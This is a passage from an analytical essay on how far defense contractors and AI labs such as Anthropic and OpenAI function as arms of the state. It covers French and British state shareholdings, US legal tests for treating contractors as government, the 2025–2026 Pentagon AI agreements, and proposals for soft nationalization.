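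Layoffs depended more on the workers' legal status than on who owned the company. When France turned its Army arsenal into a state-owned company in 1990, more than 11,000 workers kept their civil-service privileges. The naval shipyards' 26,800 employees had lifetime job security, which Dassault's employees lacked. Layoffs were expensive and politically difficult throughout French industry, but the aerospace companies still made large job cuts in 1991.

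State ownership did little to separate companies from the officials who supervised them. The French procurement agency had to approve the nationalized firms' major investments and new ventures, and its own engineers increasingly ran those firms. France had laws against officials moving to companies they had dealt with, but it never enforced them. Parliament had little say over individual weapons, so French contractors had less need than American ones to win over legislators. The contractors also kept their bargaining power with the government, which had to keep Dassault supplied with work because it had the country's only team able to design a fighter.

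The French government was not always a demanding owner either. According to a later Sénat report, the 1982 law that nationalized several industrial groups, including the electronics company Thomson, exempted them from the usual state financial controls. The government signed "plan contracts" with them that set goals for investment and jobs in return for public money. Blin and colleagues found that these contracts had no sanctions and that the government sometimes broke its own promises, for example by replacing a grant of capital with a loan. An American defense contract could bind a private company more tightly than a plan contract bound a state-owned French company.

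### Golden shares

When Britain sold British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce, it kept one special share in each, usually called a golden share, with a face value of £1. The share gives the government no ordinary votes, but the company cannot change certain parts of its constitution without the government's consent. At British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, the protected provisions limit foreign shareholdings and require the chief executive and most directors to be British. Rolls-Royce's share also protects against the sale of important parts of the business.

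A golden share therefore lets the government block a few specified changes but not run the company. The government can use it to stop a foreign buyer from taking control, but not to make the company build a factory, keep workers or lower its prices. The share costs almost nothing and leaves private shareholders with the profits and losses. The United States gets much of the same protection through its laws on foreign takeovers and its rules for companies that do secret work.

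France reached a similar result with Dassault through shareholder agreements. In 2013 the state and EADS, the Airbus group that had inherited Aérospatiale's stake, signed a pact requiring EADS to consult the state and seek a common position on Dassault's decisions, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The following year the Dassault family agreed to give the state the first right to buy any shares whose sale would take the family's holding below 40 percent, according to Aviation Week's *French state and Airbus play chess with Dassault shares*.

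These arrangements protect the company's ownership more than they direct its management. In *Ensuring A-Rated Defense Corporations Follow National Security Objectives* (2025), Thomas Verchère, a French armaments officer, proposes that the Pentagon take a more active role by buying shares in the largest contractors and nominating directors, as the French state does. He estimates that 5 percent of Lockheed Martin and RTX would cost about $13.85 billion and would probably bring a board seat and significant influence. A seat would let officials learn of a company's plans earlier, but Dassault's experience suggests that Verchère expects too much from 5 percent. The French government held 46 percent of Dassault's shares and a potential majority of the votes, yet it could not get the merger it wanted.

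## When does American law treat a contractor as part of the government?

Dassault's history shows that share ownership alone is a poor guide to whether a company is part of the state. American courts look at other things too, and they use different tests to decide whether a contractor must respect free speech, whether a state can tax it, who pays for its accidents, and whether the public can read its files. The same company can count as public under one test and private under another.

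### Constitutional limits

The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure bind the government, not private companies. To enforce them against a company, a person has to show state action, which is conduct that courts attribute to the government.

In the early 1960s, courts were fairly willing to treat a private business as part of the government. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a private restaurant in a public parking garage refused to serve Black customers. The Supreme Court held the state responsible because it owned the building and the restaurant's rent helped support the garage. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, the 1974 Jackson decision halted this expansion of what counted as government action.

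In October 1971, a private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, saying that she had not paid and had tampered with the meter. She argued that the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing. The case bears on defense firms because economists had compared them with utilities, which the government also regulates closely.

Jackson lost by six votes to three. The majority required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the particular action Jackson was complaining about, and neither detailed regulation nor a monopoly was enough to establish one (opinions reprinted in edited form in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*). Pennsylvania's utility commission had let the company's rule on disconnections take effect, but it had not ordered the company to disconnect anyone. Supplying electricity was also not a power that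 traditionally belonged only to the state, unlike running elections.

Justice Douglas objected that the majority had dismissed each connection separately when it should have considered them together. Galbraith's argument also relied on the seven marks taken together.

In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the New Perspectives School, a private school near Boston for teenagers with drug, alcohol or behavioral problems. Public agencies supplied between 90 and 99 percent of the school's budget, and none of its 50 or so students paid tuition. The school fired a counselor and five teachers who had criticized how it was run, and they sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech.

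The Court held that the school had acted privately. State rules covered matters from record-keeping to student-teacher ratios, but none had compelled or influenced the firings. The majority compared the school to companies that depend on government contracts to build ships or submarines. Those companies' acts do not become the government's, even if all their work is public. No shipbuilder was a party to the case, so the Court did not rule on defense firms, but its comparison leaves Galbraith's first mark, selling nearly everything to the Pentagon, with little legal weight.

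Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the school was different from a shipbuilder, partly because the government supervised shipbuilders less closely. That is doubtful for the largest defense contractors, which had government auditors working permanently in their plants. His better argument was that Massachusetts law required the government to educate these students, and the government had handed that duty to the school.

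### Orders and joint action

A company's decision can still count as the government's if officials forced it or took part in it. In a companion case about nursing homes, *Blum v. Yaretsky*, the Court said that the state must normally have used coercive power or encouraged the choice so significantly that it was legally the state's. Joint action requires an official to take part. The Court found state action when a creditor had a sheriff seize a debtor's property, but not when a warehouse threatened to sell a customer's goods without an official's involvement, even though a state law allowed the sale.

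By restricting access to secret work, the government could leave a defense firm little choice but to dismiss an employee. In 1953, a Navy contractor dismissed William Greene, an engineer and vice president, after the Navy told the company to keep him away from such work. Greene sued the government, and in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that the Pentagon had no authority to take away his clearance without letting him confront the witnesses against him.

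In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The regulator had allegedly offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, showed a First Amendment violation, because officials may not threaten private companies into punishing a speaker whom the officials may not punish directly.

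The NRA sued the regulator rather than the insurers. A court can therefore stop the government from coercing a company without first finding that the coercion turned the company into a public body. The case is therefore also relevant when the company itself is the target, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Companies the government creates

A company can also be part of the government itself, and then nobody has to trace each of its decisions to an official. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) concerned Amtrak, the passenger railroad that Congress set up as a corporation. The artist Michael Lebron had rented a billboard in New York's Penn Station, and Amtrak rejected his display because it was political.

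The Supreme Court held in a case about Amtrak that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law, for governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The law creating Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. But the President appointed six of its nine directors, and the Transportation Secretary chose two more because the government held all the preferred stock. Those eight chose the ninth.

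Congress's declaration could settle whether Amtrak had to follow statutes written for agencies, since Congress decides whom those statutes cover, but it could not release Amtrak from the Constitution. Twenty years later the Court held that Amtrak was also governmental when it helped write performance standards for railroads, and limited the holding to that purpose (SCOTUSblog, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*). United States Law Week (2015) reported that the justices again gave more weight to the "practical reality of federal control" than to the declaration.

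American law did not treat Comsat, the satellite company Congress created in 1962, as part of the government. Private investors supplied all its capital, and the President appointed only three of its 15 directors. Lockheed was even further from being part of the government, because Congress had not created it and shareholders elected its whole board.

Temporary government control may not make a company part of the government either. A federal agency took over the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, but in 2017 an appeals court held that it was still private for constitutional purposes because the government's control was not permanent. By this standard, the government's 10 percent stake in Intel falls far short of making the chipmaker a public body.

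### Taxes, accidents and records

States may not tax the federal government. In 1819 the Supreme Court protected the Second Bank of the United States from a Maryland tax, although the government held only a fifth of the bank's stock and appointed five of its 25 directors. Contractors today get much less protection from state taxes.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) involved companies that ran or maintained government-owned atomic laboratories. They paid workers and suppliers from a special bank account of Treasury money, so they spent only federal funds. This arrangement went further than progress payments. One of the companies, Sandia Corporation, worked without a fee.

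All of the contractors still had to pay New Mexico's taxes. The Supreme Court said that immunity from state taxes covers only the United States itself or a body so closely connected to it that the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities." The justices unanimously found that the contractors were independent. In 1999 the Court repeated the rule and said that only Congress could widen the immunity.

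The government may still end up paying a contractor's taxes. A 5 percent tax on $100 million of receipts is $5 million, which the government normally reimburses under a cost-reimbursement contract. The law still treats this as a tax on the contractor because the contractor owes it, even if the government bears the cost.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence but excludes contractors. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), a child had been hurt in a car accident on an outing run by a local antipoverty agency that depended on federal money. The Court held that the agency's workers were not federal employees because the government did not supervise its day-to-day operations, even though it required the agency to follow federal rules. A defense contractor's workers would usually fall outside the act for the same reason, since the government's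 representative at a plant might inspect a wing but didn't tell each riveter what to do.

Public funding doesn't give the public a right to see a company's files either. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors asked for the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes drugs. The Court held that the data were not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, because private researchers held them and the government had never used its right to obtain them. Pentagon auditors could read far more of a contractor's books than the public could. In 2007 Congress extended the act to records that a contractor stores for an agency, but not to the contractor's own files.

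### Defenses for following orders

Contractors usually can't claim to be the government, but they can sometimes avoid liability by showing that they followed its instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company's work building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable for work the government had directed, provided Congress had validly authorized the project.

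*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended similar protection to manufacturers of military equipment. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father claimed that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a manufacturer is protected from such state-law claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

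In two cases argued in November 2025 and decided in 2026, the Supreme Court refused to broaden these defenses. In one, immigration detainees accused GEO Group, which ran their detention center, of making them work without pay. GEO argued that it was following the government's instructions, and when a judge rejected that defense, it wanted to appeal before trial. The Court treated Yearsley as a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so GEO had to wait until after the trial to appeal, Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*. Although GEO was its own contractor, the federal government sided with the detainees on this point, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) notes that the decision settled a long-running disagreement among the appeals courts.

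The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) involved a contractor working much closer to combat. Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative employed by its subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

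A lower court had blocked the suit because Fluor was working under military command in wartime. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It assumed, as the lower court had, that Fluor had violated its instructions, so state law did not conflict with what the military wanted. The majority added that states can tax and regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless Congress says otherwise. In dissent, Justice Alito argued that the trial would probably lead a state jury to judge military decisions, including the decision to clear a former Taliban member to work on the base.

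Congress can give contractors more protection. For those in the atomic weapons testing program, it directed injury claims to the United States rather than to the contractors. A company that ran a weapons laboratory could therefore count as private when New Mexico taxed it, while the government replaced it as the defendant in lawsuits over injuries from nuclear tests.

### A firm like Lockheed in 1965

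The table applies today's tests to the firm as it was in 1965, when some of this law did not exist. Congress did not pass the Freedom of Information Act until 1966, and the Supreme Court had not yet narrowed the state action doctrine. A court in 1965 might have compared Lockheed's government-owned factory in Georgia with the restaurant in the public garage.

| Purpose | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
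| Is the whole company bound by the Constitution? | Did the government create it by special law, and does it permanently appoint most directors? | No |
| Does the Constitution limit a particular decision, such as a firing? | Did officials compel the decision or take part in it? | Usually not, unless the government ordered it |
| Can a state tax it? | Is it too closely connected to the government to be a separate entity? | Yes, it can be taxed |
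| Must the United States pay for its negligence? | Did the government supervise its day-to-day work? | Usually not |
| Is it protected if an aircraft's design injures someone? | Did the government approve precise specifications, and did the company follow them and give warning? | Yes, for features the government approved |
| Can the public demand its records? | Did an agency create or obtain them? | Only the copies an agency holds, subject to exemptions |

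The law comes closest to treating Lockheed as part of the government when the company follows a specific government instruction. Lockheed's dependence on Pentagon orders, use of government-owned facilities and government-approved accounting make little difference to any of these results.

### Two AI labs

Suppose an agency asks an AI lab to search its users' messages for signs of planned attacks and report what it finds. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a user facing prosecution would argue that the lab had acted on the government's behalf.

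If an agency asked an AI lab to search a user's messages, whether the Fourth Amendment applied would depend on how the agency asked. If the lab already screened messages for its own reasons and was free to refuse, a court would probably treat the search as private. Courts have generally treated email companies' scans for child sexual abuse material this way, because federal law requires the companies to report what they find but not to search for it. The user would have a much stronger case if the agency supplied the search terms, received regular reports and threatened to withhold contracts if the lab refused. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railroads to give but did not require, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results.

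Officials can also conduct their own search after a private one. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered an email that AOL had flagged because one attached image matched a known illegal file. AOL forwarded it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit with special duties under federal law, which opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that the center was a government entity, or at least the government's agent. An agency that received one flagged message from an AI lab and then read the user's whole history would face a similar problem.

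If the lab also closed the user's account, the user would have to link that decision to the agency, which is hard if the lab's own rules already banned the messages. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sought an order against federal officials after companies restricted their posts. They failed, largely because they could not show that official pressure had caused the restrictions.

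Even a user who proved the link might not win constitutional damages from the lab, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that people can't bring such claims against companies working for the federal government. The user could still ask a court to exclude the evidence or stop the screening, or sue under privacy statutes. The lab might then argue that it had followed the agency's instructions, but this argument, known as the Yearsley defense, requires that the agency had valid authority to give them, and no agency has authority to order an unconstitutional search.

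Suppose another lab only sells the agency a model. The lab can still close accounts, set prices and fire employees as a private company, even if the agency becomes almost its only customer. But the agency has to obey the Constitution when it uses the model. If it relies on the model to cut off someone's benefits, that person can demand fair procedure from the agency.

A lab that sold the government a standard model generally couldn't use the Boyle defense if the model caused an injury, because the government did not choose the feature that caused the harm. A lab that built a model to the agency's specifications could try to use the defense, but it might struggle to show that the specifications were precise. A developer can't specify in advance everything a language model will write, the way a contract can specify which way a helicopter's hatch must open.

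### Does the law leave a gap?

Critics think these rules let the government do through companies what it could not do itself. Marshall argued in the school case that a state should not escape constitutional limits by delegating its duty to a private organization, even if it does so only for convenience. If Massachusetts had run the school, the teachers could have claimed free-speech protection. *State Action and Student Rights*, an essay in a Yale law journal, proposes closing part of this gap by treating private schools as state actors once they enroll disabled students placed by public authorities.

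Defenders of the rules usually argue that they protect the company's freedom as well as the government's convenience. A state actor generally can't favor some opinions over others, so a newspaper that became one could no longer choose its editorials freely, and an AI lab could lose much of its discretion over what its model will discuss. Ordinary statutes also protect people in some cases where the Constitution doesn't. Labor law, for example, might have covered the firing of five of the school's staff the day after they told the board's president that they were forming a union, but they did not sue under it.

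This defense works better for a lab that sells a model than for one that searches messages at an agency's request. The seller makes its own choices, and would lose them if the law treated it as part of the government. The lab doing the search carries out the agency's choice, and constitutional limits on that search would leave the lab free to run the rest of its business. Proving what the agency asked for is difficult, especially if the request was informal and the public has no right to see the lab's records.

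Marshall accepted the value of a private sector in his Jackson dissent, but thought it hardly applied to "the only electric company in town." Users who dislike one AI lab's rules can go to another, which is a reason to leave the labs' own policies alone. But if an agency persuades all the leading labs to screen messages in the same way, users can't avoid the screening by switching among them.

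## How public are AI labs in 2026, by the measures used for other firms?

A court has to decide whether a company counts as public or private for the purpose at hand, but Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, argued in *All Organizations Are Public* (1987) that publicness is a matter of degree. In his account, it is the extent to which political authority, rather than the market, shapes an organization, whoever owns it. A tax office is very public, a defense contractor is less so, and a bakery is slightly public because it has to pass hygiene inspections.

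Later work usually divides publicness into ownership, funding and control. *Developing Organizational Leaders to Manage Publicness* gives the standard indicators as government ownership, the level of government funding and exposure to regulation. An organization can rank high on one and low on another. The New Perspectives School, whose teachers lost their free-speech case, was private but got at least 90 percent of its budget from public agencies. An electric utility may get no public money but still can't set its own prices.

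Legal ownership still matters. Researchers compared the two approaches on a sample of research and development laboratories and found that ownership and political influence each explained something the other did not. The theory also has no rule for combining its three parts into one score, so it is more useful for comparing firms on each part than for ranking them overall.

### The contract state

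In the 1960s two political scientists, Don Price and H. L. Nieburg, studied what Nieburg called the contract state, a government that does much of its work through private organizations under contract. They described it in similar terms but judged it very differently.

Price, a former federal budget official, had called the arrangement "federalism by contract" because the universities and companies, like the American states, took federal money and carried out national programs but kept their own leaders. In *The Scientific Estate* (1965), he accepted that this blurred the line between public and private. He still thought it had advantages, because the government could use the country's best scientists without making them civil servants, and the scientists kept some independence from the officials who paid them.

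Nieburg's *In the Name of Science* (1966) was much more hostile. He thought the contracts gave companies public power without public responsibility. As the government contracted out its research, it lost the staff who could judge the results and came to rely on contractors to tell it what to buy. The Air Force had already relied heavily on a contractor in the 1950s, when it hired Ramo-Wooldridge to direct other companies' technical work on its long-range missiles. Nieburg wanted the government to rebuild its own laboratories, which would have restored the yardstick that the arsenals once provided.

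### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's agreements with AI labs are a recent example of the contract state. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award had been public since June.

A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, and it may spend less. When the Pentagon awarded OpenAI's agreement, it obligated only $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, though it could add money later. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the work was due to finish by July 2026, whereas many large Pentagon computing contracts run for years. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists a smaller award to OpenAI from US Cyber Command in October 2025, for training on an AI platform, with the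 full $3.5 million obligated. Even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million under the four large agreements, that would be less than a tenth of a percent of its nearly $1 trillion annual budget.

OpenAI's large award is a fixed-amount "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. Agreements of this type are exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the requirement for certified cost data, and the usual clauses on patents and technical data. The two sides negotiate their own terms on these matters instead. GAO can generally inspect a company's records if the agreement is worth more than $5 million, unless the company has had no other auditable government work in the past year.

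### What the labs promised

In September 2026 The Intercept, a news site, published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had heavily redacted many of them. The article describes deals that went well beyond selling software.

All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on how the models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on its AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would also take part in simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of their own future models. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries used AI.

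The agreements grew as the work went on. An amendment dated February 27, 2026, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight."

These terms let the Pentagon use the models and get advice about them, but do not give it ownership of the models or a say in the rest of the labs' business. In 2025, OpenAI said the Pentagon would have to follow the company's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. A Cold War aircraft maker could hardly have set such limits on how the Air Force used its planes.

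The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer such limits. The Intercept (2026) reported separately on a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. Either way, the dispute is about how the product behaves, which the aerospace companies Weidenbaum described usually let the customer decide.

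Price might have seen OpenAI's conditions as a sign that contractors could stay independent. The risk forecasts fit Nieburg's account better. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The Pentagon can still compare forecasts from four competitors, but the Air Force in Nieburg's account could not do this once it chose a single company to direct its missile work.

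### The dependence ratio

Anthropic is the easiest lab to measure because it filed a share prospectus in 2026. A draft seen by Reuters put government contracts at less than 1 percent of annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

The company's revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third quarter, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That makes $33.2 billion in nine months. If the 1 percent limit applied to this period, government sales were below $332 million:

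dependence ratio = government sales / total sales < 332 / 33,242 = 1 percent

Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million from the Pentagon in those nine months, the ratio for that agreement would have been 0.6 percent. In 1962, Lockheed's ratio was 81 percent and General Motors' was 3 percent.

The figure may be low partly because Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon early in the year. Its executives told a court that the dispute put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. But even $500 million would have been 1.5 percent of the nine-month total.

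Anthropic would be very far from Galbraith's 75 percent threshold even with the Pentagon's full support. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year. If commercial sales stayed at roughly that level, the government would have to buy another $204 billion a year, about a fifth of the Pentagon's budget, to make up three-quarters of the total. A lab could reach the threshold more easily if it lost its commercial customers.

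The ratio misses some of the government's influence because, like Weidenbaum's, it leaves out indirect sales. Anthropic's models also reach agencies through cloud companies and other partners, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. Anthropic's executives also warned that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon.

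Revenue is also a poor measure of how much the government uses a product it gets almost free. In August 2025 GSA (2025), the agency that buys for the rest of the federal government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 per agency. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT through its existing agreements. At an assumed commercial price of $300 per person per year, access for a million people would bring in $300 million a year.

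A company-wide ratio is also a poor measure of an AI lab that sits inside a larger company. Google sells mostly to advertisers and other businesses, so its ratio would be low even if its AI division did a lot of military work. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which told investors that good relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

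### Plant, profit and the seven marks

The aerospace companies Weidenbaum studied owned little plant because the government supplied much of it. AI labs also use a lot of equipment they don't own, but they mostly rent it from other private companies. Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic owes it whether or not the government buys anything.

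Anthropic's profits are no easier to compare with those of the aerospace firms. It had an operating profit of 8.4 percent of revenue in the second quarter and an operating loss of 3.3 percent in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive computing rented at short notice. It also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier, whereas sales at the aerospace firms Weidenbaum studied grew by 170 percent in ten years. With growth that fast, a ratio based on one year's accounts could be badly out of date by the time anyone calculates it.

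Anthropic lacks most of Galbraith's seven marks. It sells little to the Pentagon and uses mostly privately owned facilities. Its working capital came from investors, not progress payments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The prototype agreements are also not subject to the detailed accounting rules Galbraith had in mind.

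The labs also have competitors. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified networks, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept. Replacing the maker of a missile or a fighter would have taken years. A lab could still become that hard to replace if it pulled well ahead of the others, or if military systems became too closely tied to its model.

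AI labs show the other two marks, guidance on management and former officers on the staff, to a small extent. Embedded engineers and regular briefings give a lab more contact with its customer, but they don't let officials choose its managers or approve its spending. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In 2025 the Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, a lieutenant colonel in the reserve. These are individual cases, and nobody has published a count of former officers at the labs comparable to Senator Proxmire's list of 2,072.

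### Three firms side by side

The table compares Anthropic with two companies at a time when each had a strong claim to be at least partly public.

| | Lockheed, 1962 | British Aerospace, 1978 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned it? | Private shareholders | The government | Private shareholders |
| Who chose the directors? | Shareholders | A government minister | A trust chooses most of them, and the founders have a majority of votes for the rest |
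| What did the government buy? | 81% of sales | Much of its military output, but the company also sold airliners and exports | Less than 1% of sales |
| Who supplied the capital? | Shareholders, lenders and the government | Mainly the government | Mainly private investors |
| Who decided what to make? | The Pentagon, with the company's advice | The company, with government approval for major projects | The company |
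| Who bore the losses? | Mainly shareholders | Taxpayers | Shareholders |
| Could the government stop sales abroad? | Yes, for weapons | Yes, for weapons | Yes, including for some models |

Lockheed was highly public in its funding, and British Aerospace in its ownership. Anthropic is close to the private end on both measures. Galbraith was looking for signs that a privately owned firm was really public, so his marks did not include ownership. They would therefore have missed the most obvious fact about British Aerospace, which was its state ownership.

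Anthropic's unusual structure doesn't make it public in Bozeman's sense. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, and a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on other matters. Private individuals, not government appointees, therefore decide what the public benefit requires.

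### Permission, computing power and clearances

The government influences Anthropic most through control, the third part of publicness. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions.

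Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If an order stopped half of those sales, the company would lose more in four days than the most it could have earned from the government in nine months. The government has more power over Anthropic than a customer buying less than 1 percent of its output normally would, because it can also restrict what the company sells to everyone else. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

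Government power over releases doesn't by itself make a lab semi-nationalized. Drug companies need the government's permission for every new medicine, and they are still ordinary private businesses. But they know in advance what evidence the regulator wants and how it will decide. A lab that has to negotiate each release with officials, without settled rules, is more like a contractor waiting for the Pentagon to approve a design.

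The government could also gain some control over the labs through computing power. A lab can replace a lost government contract with commercial work, but it can't train or run a model without chips, electricity and data centers. Officials can affect all of these through export rules, permits and the Defense Production Act. For now, the labs depend far more on private suppliers than on the government. Anthropic's largest commitments are to companies such as Google, which also competes with it.

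Security clearances let the government decide who can do classified work, as William Greene's dismissal in 1953 showed. OpenAI's engineers need clearances to work with the military's classified systems, but most lab employees work on commercial products and don't need them. If the government classified a lab's most advanced research, as it did with nuclear weapons design, officials could decide which of the lab's scientists were allowed to continue, even if the lab's dependence ratio stayed below 1 percent.

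## Could an AI lab become an organ of the state without being owned by it?

If the government classified a lab's research, officials could decide who worked on it, but the lab would still choose its customers and prices. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that officials would add other powers as their worries about national security grew, until the government had much of an owner's control without owning the lab. The group called this soft nationalization.

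### How separate tools could add up

Convergence Analysis thought outright nationalization was unlikely. A lab like Google's is closely tied to the rest of a huge company, and taking it over would be expensive, invite lawsuits and perhaps slow the research that officials want to protect. The government also doesn't need every kind of control. It may want to keep a model away from China or use it in a cyber operation without wanting to run the company's chatbot business.

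The group listed thirteen sets of tools, each running from mild to severe. Oversight could range from reports to a government representative stationed in the lab, and limits on development from notice of large training runs to a ban. Many of these tools have precedents in other industries. Nuclear plants, for example, have resident inspectors.

Those industries are still largely private, so the argument depends on combining the tools. Suppose a lab needs clearances for its senior researchers, a permit for the computers it trains on, and approval for every release. Its directors can still set salaries and prices, but they can't freely decide who does the work, how much to do, or when to sell the result.

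The theory of soft nationalization is hard to test, because almost any new rule counts as a step toward it. It also assumes that partial control would satisfy officials. If they believed an AI system could decide a war, the drawbacks of a takeover might not deter them. Convergence Analysis kept full nationalization as a last resort for this reason.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes a similar forecast. The government would first demand information, then require its permission for some releases, then draw the labs into classified work and direct part of their capacity. The result would look like the defense industry, with private owners, secret projects and government priority in a crisis. The essay adds that China can already steer its labs through licenses, procurement and the supply of computing power, so it has little reason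 to seize them.

### Four routes to control

The tools work in different ways, depending on why the company complies:

| Route | Why the company complies | Cold War contractors | AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on government money | It can't afford to lose the customer | The main route | Slight, at least for Anthropic |
| Legal compulsion | Refusing would break the law | Available from 1950 | Threatened in February |
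| Control over release and security | It can't sell or hire without permission | Export approval and security clearances | Used in June |
| Part ownership | The government has votes or a veto | Common in France, not in the United States | Under discussion |

The American contractors came under government influence mainly through money. The government could also compel them to put its orders first, but this power mattered little with a company like McDonnell, which had few other orders. An AI lab with a large commercial business can turn down government money, so officials who want to control it have to rely more on the other three routes.

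### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a supplier could not forbid any use the law allowed.

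On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The Pentagon could argue that elected officials answer for military operations, and that a software supplier should not be able to veto lawful ones. Anthropic could argue that a private company may decide what it sells and for what purpose, and that existing law did not yet adequately address what AI made possible.

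### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms, as the former lab engineer jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The 1950 act, which Congress has renewed many times, lets the government put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay companies to expand production, and collect information about industry. It also gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

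The first power is the most coercive. Suppose commercial customers have reserved all of a lab's computing capacity, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 5 percent of it. The lab has to fill the Pentagon's order and cut back its commercial customers, and the act protects the lab if those customers sue.

But the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its terms, not to fill the Pentagon's orders first. Under the act's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already varied its terms for national security customers, and that the exception for regular terms covers matters like price and payment, not how the buyer uses the product.

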